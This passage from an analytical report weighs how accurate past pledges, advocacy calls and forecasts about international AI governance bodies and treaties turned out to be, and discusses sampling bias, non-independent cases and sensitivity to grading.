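| | Lenient | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Governments' pledges were wrong mainly about timing. Of the five that failed the strict reading, four were met late. The fifth was Sunak's promise of a series of *safety* summits, and later hosts changed the topic. No settled pledge failed the lenient reading. Governments mostly promised things they could arrange themselves, often when the arrangements were already well advanced.

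Calls, by contrast, went wrong because the speakers wanted stronger powers and faster action than governments would accept. The only call met under the strict reading was the UN advisory body's advice not to create an agency yet, which required no action from governments.

The forecasts made in words were not consistently too high or too low. Two correct ones were cautious or made close to the event, and the newspapers expected too much of Biden and Xi. The largest error among the numerical forecasts was an underestimate, which gave an American reporting rule a 15% chance. Traders aimed too high when they gave a treaty on autonomous weapons a 38% chance within six months.

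This comparison supports the idea that advocates ask for more than they expect. If their calls were honest predictions, advocates would be much worse than forecasters at judging governments, though many of them know the subject well. It is more likely that advocates and forecasters had different aims. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, found that people who want limits on AI mostly want treaties to enforce them, while others consider treaties infeasible in the short to medium term. Some proposers consider a treaty between two countries a more realistic start.

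In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. They wrote that interest in international rules was widespread but few people had drafted any. They also thought the race to build extremely powerful AI would probably continue unless regulation stopped it. That is a reason to want a treaty, but it is not a forecast of whether governments will sign one.

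However, advocacy does not explain why governments missed their own deadlines, or why forecasters who weren't campaigning for anything gave an inspecting agency close to even odds.

### Whether famous proposals are a fair sample

Most of the graded calls came from well-known people or organisations, and fame could bias the results in either direction.

Lists of treaties show how strong this kind of bias can be. KEI found that negotiators usually agreed on a text in less than four years, and often in less than two, but it looked only at successful negotiations and was arguing against an American claim that treaties take a very long time. Bennett chose his ten treaties partly for their ratifications and compliance, so even his long timetables come from relatively successful cases.

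A list that includes failures gives a different result. According to the Union of International Associations (UIA), 43 of the 53 inter-American treaties deposited with the Organization of American States had entered into force by July 1984. An average of only the treaties in force would leave out the other 10, almost a fifth of the total.

On the lenient reading, governments have met five of the 15 graded calls on AI, or 33%. An obvious check on that rate is the list of 49 proposed institutions that Maas and Villalobos compiled in 2023. If 45 of those proposals were not among the graded calls, and governments had acted on none of those 45, the success rate would be five out of 60, or 8%.

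Obscure proposals could also weaken the finding about powers. Many bodies on the list would pool research or share the benefits of AI without inspecting anyone. If most of them were never created, bodies without powers would have a much worse record than the famous cases suggest. Including treaty drafts such as Miotti and Wasil's would also add failures among proposals for bodies with powers. A grader could settle this by scoring 15 or 20 proposals drawn at random from the list.

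### How many separate cases there are

American policy influenced many of these outcomes, so they are not independent tests. An agency that inspects the largest AI developers needs American consent, and so do talks between the United States and China. The United States also helped weaken the text on autonomous weapons.

Both the United States and Russia were obstacles. According to Løvold, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November weapons conference, so a friendlier American government would still have faced a Russian veto.

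The human rights convention depends even less on the United States. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that ten of its 21 signatories signed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The treaty can also take effect without US ratification. The governments delaying it are mostly European ones that have signed but not ratified it.

The subject of a treaty may be another shared cause. Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) examined negotiations on 168 agreements. When an international organisation made the first proposal, talks took longer if they concerned security and less time if they concerned other subjects. The Council of Europe's two-year negotiation on human rights fits that pattern. One case can't confirm that the pattern holds for AI, but the pattern suggests that governments might resist powers over military AI whoever is US president.

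These links can have a large effect on the evidence. On the lenient reading, for example, 12 of the 20 statements about bodies and powers were fully met, but none of the six about powers was.

| How the cases are counted | Bodies or meetings | Powers | Chance of so clear a split if powers made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement separately | 14 | 6 | 0.07% |
| One case for each episode | 5 | 4 | 0.8% |
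| All the failures on powers as one case | 5 | 1 | 17% |

The five episodes in the second row are the Canadian-French panel, the UN panel and forum, a world AI organisation, the summits, and the US–China talks. Each produced at least a recognisable version of what someone expected. The four on the other side are the agency, the weapons treaty, the red lines, and the pledge expected of Biden and Xi, none of which was fully met.

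The last row assumes that American policy alone caused all four failures. Løvold's account shows this is too pessimistic, so the second row is probably closer to the truth. But even 0.8% overstates the evidence, because anyone who looks for patterns in past events will find some that are due to chance.

### Changing the grade of one treaty

The overall count depends on how the Council of Europe's convention is scored. On the lenient reading, five of the seven milestones have been met, and the median wait is 2.4 years.

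Suppose a grader decides that a binding treaty has not arrived until it binds someone, and changes nothing else.

| Treatment of the convention | Milestones that have arrived | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived when it opened for signature | 5 of 7 | 2.4 years |
| Still waiting to enter into force | 4 of 7 | At least 3.5 years |
| Left out | 4 of 6 | At least 2.7 years |

Without the convention, the median falls halfway between the forum's 1.8 years and the next-longest wait, the inspecting agency's 3.5 years so far. If the grader also required governments to approve the scientific panel's text, only three of the seven milestones would have been reached.

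The strict count could change just as easily. If the convention entered into force in April 2027, the number of arrivals would rise from three to four. The median wait would then be about five years, unless an inspecting agency was created before May 2028.
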